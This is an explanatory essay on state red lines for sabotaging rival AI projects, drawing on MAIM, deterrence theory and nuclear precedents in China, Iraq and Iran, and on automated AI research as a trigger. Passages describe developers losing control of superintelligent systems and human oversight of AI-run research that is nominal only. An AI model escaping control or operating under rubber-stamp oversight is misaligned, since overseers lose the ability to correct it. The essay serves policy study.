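# Red Lines for Sabotaging a Rival State's AI Project

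## What a red line has to do

In international politics, a red line is an action or development that a state says, or lets others infer, will bring a forceful response. Familiar examples include the invasion of an ally and a rival's nuclear test. Since 2025, strategists have debated whether states could also draw red lines around artificial intelligence, so that a government close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI system would expect sabotage. Sabotage here means deliberately disabling or degrading a rival's AI project, whether by covert interference with a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), open attack on a datacenter, or something in between. Most of the debate is about the United States and China.

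The worry behind such a red line is that a rival's AI could upset the balance of power. Several American companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might follow soon after. A state that alone had such systems might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI can provide this advantage, but foreign governments may still fear it. A government that does has to decide in advance what would make it act, because a rival that already had the advantage could presumably stop it from acting. It needs a trigger, an observed fact that it will take as proof that the rival has crossed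 the line.

### The case for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the idea its best-known form and its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts with a government watching a rival's project. If the project succeeds, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else. If it goes wrong, its builders may lose control of a superintelligent system, and the harm would spread beyond their border. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it has reason to disable the project before it finishes.

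The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. The three argue that no power will make a serious bid for dominance if every power can foresee the sabotage. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, they predicted that this would become the default once governments became aware of it.

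The proposed response is an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical attack on datacenters to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, argues that the ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether mild measures are enough, which it cannot know beforehand. The rungs also require very different amounts of proof. A state can spy on a laboratory without any trigger, but to bomb one it needs a fact it could defend to its allies and its own public.

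In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would be worth such a risk. They point out that capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, leaving nobody far ahead, that a rival could steal the leader's models, and that nuclear forces may be hard enough to survive an AI-assisted first strike. A defender of the MAIM paper replied beneath their article that the gap between states is what matters. If AI progress sped up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a very large one. The two sides disagree about how fast AI will progress, and neither can settle that now.

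The fear has some basis in history. States that expected a rival to overtake them have sometimes chosen preventive war, which targets a danger expected later, whereas a preemptive attack targets one believed imminent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mostly doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the paper adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at explosive speed. Much therefore depends on what could make such rapid self-improvement evident to a foreign government.

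A few analysts at RAND, the American policy research institute, want to reduce the need for a red line rather than perfect one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also bases its strategy on resilience. Resilience reduces the need for a line because a state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack at the first sign of one.

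### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading another party not to take an action by threatening a bad outcome if it does. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the action fail, as when a state arms its neighbor so that an invasion will stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, for instance through sanctions, so that the aggressor ends up worse off even if the invasion succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, provided the threat is believable.

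MAIM relies mostly on denial, and the lower rungs of its ladder target only the AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that halts its program under threat loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to continue, because it makes the rival spend money on protecting its facilities, steers it toward less alarming methods, and exposes its intentions if it refuses every demand for openness. MIRI is less optimistic. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that believes world dominance is at stake will accept the delay, and the threat will have to expand to punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

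Classic denial also has a clearer trigger than MAIM. In The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), the trigger is physical contact with an invading army, which leaves little room for misreading, so the defender does not have to decide when the war has started. A state that sabotages a datacenter acts inside its rival's territory, at a time it chooses, based on reports from its intelligence services.

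### Seven conditions and three tests

Abecassis drew on the established literature, above all Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence, to compile a checklist in MIRI's essay. Deterrence works if:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. the rival believes that it has the means to carry out the threat;
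5. the rival believes that it has the will;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits in the first place.

Conditions four to seven concern the threat, and the two camps read them very differently. On the means of sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier datacenters are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that supply chains for AI chips are fragile. Wildeford and Delaney reply, in effect, that owners can rebuild datacenters and move training elsewhere. They also doubt that states would have the will to attack. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that risk might deter a Chinese leader from threatening to sabotage an American project. A cautious rival might hold back for fear of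 losing a huge investment, but gamble if it believed everything was at stake.

Even a state with ample means and firm resolve has to know when to act. Conditions one to three address this, and they are a fair test of any proposed red line.

*The danger lies beyond the line.* A state must not be able to reach the feared capability without crossing the line. AI makes this hard because its capabilities advance broadly. A company that trains a better programming model has probably also trained a better AI researcher, even if it didn't mean to. Developers can also add abilities after training, through further tuning or tools, and they often cannot predict how much the model will gain. This invites salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. The MAIM proposal's preferred line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their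 successors without human researchers, and progress toward that has so far been gradual. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the part AI coding agents already play in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. No government has treated this as a reason to attack.

*The deterring state can see the crossing in time.* Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at MIRI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states must detect a dangerous project and respond to it within the breakout time, the time a state needs to get from permitted activity to the capability its rival fears. If a project needs a year and the rival's spies and saboteurs need six months to detect and stop it, the red line may work. If the project needs three weeks, the line is useless even when the spies are excellent. Barnett and Scher suggest improving the odds through better visibility, for example with agreed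 monitoring, and through longer breakout times, for example by dismantling datacenters. But they warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout may be quick even with little compute. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, which analysts count in chips or in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

For a rival government to see whether a red line has been crossed, a laboratory's security must be weak enough to let that government see in but strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals. Inspections would solve this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing it cannot yet detect. The objection is strong against a regime that begins with a precise line, but weaker against one that begins with ordinary espionage, which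 needs no consent.

A state that monitors its rivals poorly can act on a threat that isn't there, which is a false alarm, or fail to see a real one, which is a missed warning. The American military came close to a false alarm in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report, circulated within the military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials found the error only shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence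 nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Had the operation gone ahead, the boarding party could at least have searched the hold. A physical search can't show whether an AI model is skilled at designing better models.

Missed warnings are just as easy to imagine. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on reliable observation and that this is harder to achieve than the MAIM proposal suggests. A project might hide its training or spread it over many sites, and a government that thinks superintelligence is fantasy will not recognize the evidence. A state that acts on thin evidence will usually miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more innocent ones. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility pushes states toward early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence itself and expect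 agreed escalation ladders and verification to reduce the danger. Even if they are right about the cause, a state that announces a red line ties its credibility to reading the evidence correctly.

The rival has to know where the line is. Wildeford and Delaney say that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a datacenter as outrageous. A red line would have to reverse these attitudes and persuade the rival that the threat is real. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will shift as officials understand the stakes, and they defend strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving it unclear exactly what would bring a response. But they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape expectations.

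These demands conflict. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A count of chips is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but a state can own many chips and do nothing alarming with them. "A bid for dominance" names the danger exactly, but satellites can't detect it. MIRI would draw the line much further from the danger, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. This allows more time to respond, but it also forbids a good deal of harmless and profitable work, and it turns what might have been a preemptive attack into a preventive one.

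### The missile launch and the training run

Nuclear deterrence avoids most of this trouble, as a little algebra shows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares the two situations. In its nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage if it does not, I is the amount spent on the attempt, and V is the prize. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

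If an attack costs almost nothing to mount and has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth at least as much as the damage risked. With a 10% chance it must be worth nine times as much, and with a 1% chance, 99 times. Hardly any prize is big enough to justify attacking an arsenal that will almost surely survive, so both sides can safely wait. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting is not safe. If the leader succeeds, the follower is left with next to nothing, and if the leader loses control of its system, the follower shares the ruin. This result depends heavily on the assumption that AGI brings total domination, which Wildeford and Delaney dispute. But a government that believes it has to act before AGI exists, on much weaker evidence than a missile launch would provide.

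Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A launch is an unmistakable event, the target can see the missiles coming, and it knows who sent them. The target's own weapons would survive the attack and get through in reply. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. For AI, they find the clear event, visibility, attribution and shared understanding missing, and the other three features in doubt. There is no clear event because a laboratory's models get somewhat better every few months, and no single improvement can be identified as the attack.

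Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM works by preemption, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. That removes part of the list, but it makes a clear event and visibility more important, because a state that acts before it is attacked can't use the attack as its trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a comparison with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. Wildeford and Delaney allow for something similar in a footnote. They say that for countries outside the officially recognized nuclear powers, building the bomb is itself the red line, and they think that line is also quite clear and visible. Governments have had to apply it to real programs, with incomplete intelligence, since the 1960s.

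## Nuclear precedents: China, Iraq and Iran

### China: an attack planned and dropped

In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered using force to stop China from building its first atomic bomb. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

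*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to trace how far the United States went in considering action against China's nuclear program. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, told the head of the CIA that the president wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the program. By December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for a conventional bombing campaign. It required a very large number of flights, which is probably why the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Meanwhile, the CIA discussed commando raids with Taiwan. Kennedy had doubts about the raids and asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men.

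The Americans wanted Soviet help, or at least Soviet consent. The Joint Chiefs thought it could decide whether a raid led to escalation or to quick Chinese acquiescence. But when Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed it, saying that a China with the bomb would become more restrained. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador in May 1963 and again in September 1964, without success either time.

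A country can build a bomb from plutonium, which it makes in a reactor, or from uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235. CIA analysts wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had. In March 1963 a spy plane photographed a plant at Baotou that looked like a French plutonium reactor, and the analysts mistook it for one. They judged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou too small, because it had room for about 1,800 compressor stages and they believed a bomb needed 4,000. But Lanzhou was only months away from making bomb material. Taiwan's intelligence service believed the plant was already active, and nobody in Washington seems to have paid attention.

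In August 1964, American analysts identified a nuclear test site in satellite photographs of Lop Nur, in China's western desert. They thought it could be ready within two months but still predicted no test before the end of the year, because they believed Baotou could not have produced enough plutonium by then. On October 15, CIA scientists revised the forecast to some time in the next six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. The analysts had discounted the evidence from the test site because they assumed the bomb would use plutonium from Baotou. Debris collected by American aircraft contained uranium-235, which meant that a raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant standing.

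Better intelligence probably would not have led to an attack, though, because by then officials had come to see the danger differently. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power, since the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same. In April 1964 he examined the methods of attack and noted that the Americans might not know all the targets. A successful raid would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground, and it might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. World opinion might accept an attack on a country that was openly violating an arms control treaty, but no suitable treaty existed, and by the time one did, China would have the bomb.

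On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. He was also weeks away from an election, running as the candidate of peace.

Earlier that month William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, had proposed something close to a public red line. He wanted the secretary of state to hint in a speech that the United States might attack the Chinese facilities. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese foil the attack, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. Anyone who announces a red line for AI has the same problem, since the rival learns what to protect as well as what to avoid.

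China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power, and Burr and Richelson think few people would now dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The comparison with AI is limited, because Robert Johnson could be calm about the Chinese test knowing that American superiority would survive it, whereas MAIM's advocates fear that a rival's superintelligence would end that superiority.

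### Iraq: a reactor and a false alarm

Israel did attack when it faced a similar choice. In the late 1970s France was building a research reactor near Baghdad, which the French called Osirak. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, renouncing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Israel still expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

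Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* recounts how Israel tried to stop the project. Israel first asked France and the United States to halt construction. In the spring of 1979 it covertly bombed the reactor core, which was awaiting shipment in a French port. The blast damaged the core without destroying it, and France and Iraq carried on. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's steps closely resembled the escalation ladder that the MAIM paper recommends.

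Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, defended the timing by saying that the reactor would soon be running, after which an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. American planners had the same worry in 1963, when they tried and failed to get an infrared camera over Baotou, in China, to learn whether the supposed reactor there was already running. Such a deadline pushes a government to act early, when its evidence about the rival's purpose is weakest.

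Many people came to regard the raid as a success. Israel said it had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing". But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid both forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route and led it to start a covert weapons program. Iraqi scientists described the earlier effort as directionless and disorganized. After the raid, Saddam Hussein oversaw the work himself and had his scientists try several methods of enrichment at once. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, he also committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. By 1991 Iraq was close to having a bomb.

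The reactor had been a poor route to a bomb anyway. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it was badly suited to making plutonium. To use it for weapons, Iraq would have had to divert the fuel, or shut the reactor down and extract plutonium, while hiding this from the inspectors and from the French, who had promised to close the reactor if they caught Iraq trying.

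Israel was right about Saddam's ambitions, however. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found in captured Iraqi records that he hoped a bomb would neutralize Israel's own arsenal, so that he could start a bloody conventional war. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli institute INSS, also defends the raid. It maintains that events after the strikes on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 held both programs back for much longer than the physical damage would have. In Iraq's case the main event was the 1991 Gulf War, after which UN inspectors found and dismantled the hidden program. Fields thinks Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon capability by the middle or late 1990s, so it is hard to credit the raid with the delay.

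The raid is also the standard test of the difference between preemptive attack, which responds to an imminent danger, and preventive attack, which responds to a more distant one. Its defenders call it preemptive, but on Braut-Hegghammer's account it was preventive, because the danger was years away and the reactor was meant to build up know-how. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, her Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, argues that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A beginner may decide that rebuilding isn't worth the effort, while a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger reason to finish. If the same holds for AI, leading American and Chinese laboratories are the worst targets, because their researchers would still know how to build the next model after losing a datacenter.

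The size of the nuclear program that inspectors found in Iraq in 1991 shocked Western intelligence agencies, which had missed a warning and were determined not to miss another. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Much of their case rested on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main finding.

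By then Iraq had let inspectors back in. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. Their own search team then established that Saddam had ended the program in 1991, and that he had kept some doubt alive about his weapons so that Iran would fear him. Inspectors had access before the war, but American officials gave little weight to their finding nothing because Iraq had fooled inspectors before.

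### Iran: a line drawn in uranium

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew the best-known nuclear red line at the UN General Assembly in September 2012. On a cartoon of a bomb, he marked the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to move on to the final stage. He explained that he had based the line on uranium because outsiders could observe enrichment. The plants were large and known, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which spies might not find in time.

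Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20%, which explains the position of the line. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. Roughly 140 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment, 5 kilograms of uranium contain the same amount, compared with 1.7 kilograms at 60% and 1.1 kilograms at 90%.

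For a nuclear program, breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts estimate it by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the work the installed centrifuges can do in a day. A state can shorten its breakout time by enriching its stock further, enlarging the stock, or installing more or better centrifuges. The estimate excludes the time needed to build a usable weapon, which would take additional months or longer, in places that inspectors may never see.

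Outside analysts translated Netanyahu's line into about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, in the gas form that centrifuges use. By early 2013 Iran had made more than that in total, but it kept converting some of the gas into oxide powder to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA counted 167 kilograms of the gas in February 2013 and 196 in November. Iran stayed below the line, but its breakout time still shrank because it installed thousands of centrifuges, including the first of a faster type. Netanyahu's supporters could say that the threat had limited the one quantity he named. But Iran also had a practical use for the fuel, and sanctions were hurting it, so nobody can tell how much of its restraint was due to the line.

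Diplomacy then lengthened breakout time more reliably. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67% and its stock at 300 kilograms, and the American government estimated that this raised breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Fields notes that the IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits one at a time. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By the spring of 2022 it had more 20% uranium than Netanyahu's red line allowed. He was out of office by then, and Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants for another three years. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

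When Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, almost nobody disputed how much uranium Iran had. According to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms per bomb, which is consistent with the warning by its head, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could build as many as ten. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

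The dispute was over Iran's intentions. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that American agencies still believed Iran was not building a bomb and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The agencies did call Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps toward a weapon and could have one within months. Trump said he didn't care what Gabbard had said, and on June 22 American bombers joined the attack. So in the precedent that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer for MAIM, one attacker's own intelligence agencies had not found that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

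The strikes also made the uranium harder to monitor. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and the agency's figure for the stock dates from June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing, and inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day of the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

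The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei, whose decision American analysts had been trying to discern. The war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft that officials read to reporters required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. There was more fighting by July, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) indicates.

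In November the United States and Iran were negotiating quietly, and Trump suggested that diplomacy could avert another major round (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, according to *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (International Business Times, 2026). It also told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments responded by accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Seventeen months after the first strikes, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how much of the uranium was left or where it was.

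### What the law accepts as a reason

The UN Charter of 1945 bars states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in June 2025 had a nuclear weapon when it was struck, so anyone defending those strikes as self-defense against a future bomb has to argue that a state may use force before it is attacked.

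The argument usually goes back to the *Caroline*, a small American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it toward the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show that its need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its response was not excessive. A preemptive attack can meet this test, but a preventive one cannot, because a state that fears a danger years away has time to deliberate.

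Some lawyers read Article 51 strictly and reject force even against an imminent attack. In 2004 a UN panel of senior statesmen accepted force in that case, but said that a government worried about a more distant attack should take its evidence to the Security Council. The Bush administration had argued in 2002 that the idea of imminence must adapt to weapons of mass destruction, which a state can hide and use without warning, but few governments agreed.

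The UN Security Council has ruled on only one of these cases, Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defense, but on June 19, 1981, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favor. The resolution strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program, and found that Iraq deserved redress. It also called on Israel to refrain from such attacks "or threats thereof" and to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. No such resolution could pass after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, because the United States took part in them and holds a veto.

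An open attack on an AI project would be harder to defend than any of these strikes. Bombing a datacenter is plainly a use of force, and training a model is not an armed attack. Iraq and Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but no treaty forbids building superintelligence. The attacked state could invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter and lawfully strike back, and in the case most strategists have in mind, it would have nuclear weapons.

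When the RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. The nearest legal support comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by independent lawyers working at NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. Most of them thought that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is not imminent. A government that expected to be helpless after a rival's breakthrough could argue that it was in that window. But it would still have to show that the rival had decided to attack, and a company training a model to sell has made no such decision.

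Covert interference is somewhat easier to defend legally. International law has no general ban on spying. Interference that slows a training run without breaking anything probably isn't a use of force, though it may still be an unlawful intervention, and the victim could respond with measures short of force. Physical destruction is more likely to count as force. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. The Tallinn Manual classes this as a use of force, but its experts disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack. Secrecy does not make such an act lawful, but it lets the saboteur avoid justifying itself unless someone proves what it did.

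A red line takes away some of that protection, because a state that announces what it will sabotage becomes the first suspect when sabotage occurs. The announcement may itself be unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring readiness to carry it out is also illegal. Governments still make such threats, as Netanyahu did at the UN General Assembly.

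The lawyers and the strategists both have to prove intent, and the nuclear cases show how hard that is even in good conditions. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, yet the American and Israeli governments still disagreed with the American intelligence agencies about its purpose. No inspectors visit AI laboratories on behalf of foreign governments, and computing power, the closest thing AI has to uranium, mostly serves ordinary business. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would therefore have to argue about the rival's capabilities before it could argue about its intentions.

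## Fully automated AI research

The red line that strategists propose most often is AI that does AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", which excludes the help that AI tools already give human researchers. They mean a large population of AI systems that together design the next generation, which then designs the one after that. They prefer their term to "recursive self-improvement" because the latter suggests a single program editing itself.

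Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine as capable as a person would soon surpass people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines in ever faster cycles. Hendrycks and colleagues think fully automated AI research could lead to such an explosion, but they argue that it would be dangerous even if it didn't, because fast progress alone might put one country years ahead of the rest. They also expect that a developer who ran the process at full speed would lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this gives even the developer's allies a reason to object.

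*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against drawing the line at AGI. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system might threaten national security before it could fold clothes, and nobody would agree on when AGI arrived. The paper instead proposes watching for sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Its concern about virology is mostly terrorism. It links automated research most closely to a state's bid for dominance, because that ability would speed up the development of all the others.

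### The price of a three-month delay

In the MAIM paper's example, a company builds an AI system that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. That is equivalent in labor to a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that overall progress becomes ten times faster, so that a decade of AI development fits into a year. There are good reasons not to assume a millionfold speedup, since the copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and some experiments take weeks regardless of how many researchers there are.

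On that assumption, the project can advance a long way while a watching government hesitates. If the government's intelligence service needs two months to recognize that the rival has automated its AI research, and its leaders need another month to decide what to do, the project will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace. That is roughly the progress made between the first version of ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the reasoning models of spring 2025.

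Governments have often taken longer than three months to make such decisions. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations spent about 20 months, from January 1963 to September 1964, deciding what to do about China's bomb. At ten times the old pace, AI would make almost 17 years' worth of progress in 20 months.

A recursion would also widen a small lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that Chinese models trail the frontier by around eight months. If an American laboratory started a tenfold recursion and a Chinese one reached the same starting point eight months later, the American laboratory would by then have made the equivalent of 80 months of progress at the old pace, a lead of more than six and a half years. This assumes that the tenfold pace lasts. It might slow sooner or climb further, and nobody has yet observed a recursion.

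### A line with no natural edge

A simple formula shows why "fully automated" is hard to use as a boundary. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work of AI research, measured by the time that work used to take, and does it s times faster than people did. People do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from any laboratory.

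In the MAIM paper's example, AI works 100 times as fast as human researchers. If AI does half the work at that speed, research goes only about twice as fast, because the human half takes as long as before. Research goes about 9 times as fast if AI does 90% of the work, about 50 times as fast at 99%, and 100 times as fast at 100%. Automating the last 1% of the work therefore adds about as much speed as automating the first 99%.

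This makes a red line hard to enforce. A foreign analyst could never measure exactly what share of the work AI does (f). If the true figure is 90% and the estimate may be off by five points either way, the estimated speedup could be anywhere from 6 to 17 times. The tenfold pace in the MAIM paper arrives when AI does about 91% of the work, so a state that waited until AI did all of it would act too late. Moving the line to 91% would not solve the problem, because the right position depends on how much faster AI works than people (s). If AI is ten times faster, research reaches a tenfold pace only when AI does all the work.

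The formula assumes people stay at their old tasks. A real company would move its researchers to whatever AI couldn't yet do, which would raise the speedup in the middle of the range. The formula also allows f to reach 100%. If research always involves some waiting that AI can't shorten, for chips or for results, f stays below 100% and the speedup never makes its steep final rise.

Another weakness of the definition is that a company can avoid meeting it by keeping one person involved. An engineer who approved hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day without reading them would technically keep the research short of full automation. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of the difference between nominal and real oversight, since they say that *meaningful* human inspection would slow a recursion greatly. Speed could therefore serve as a rough test, because people can't be checking much of a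 project's work if it is moving ten times faster than before. The paper ends by imagining a slow recursion under international supervision, so states that adopted this red line would eventually have to tell a supervised recursion from a secret one.

### Too late or too early

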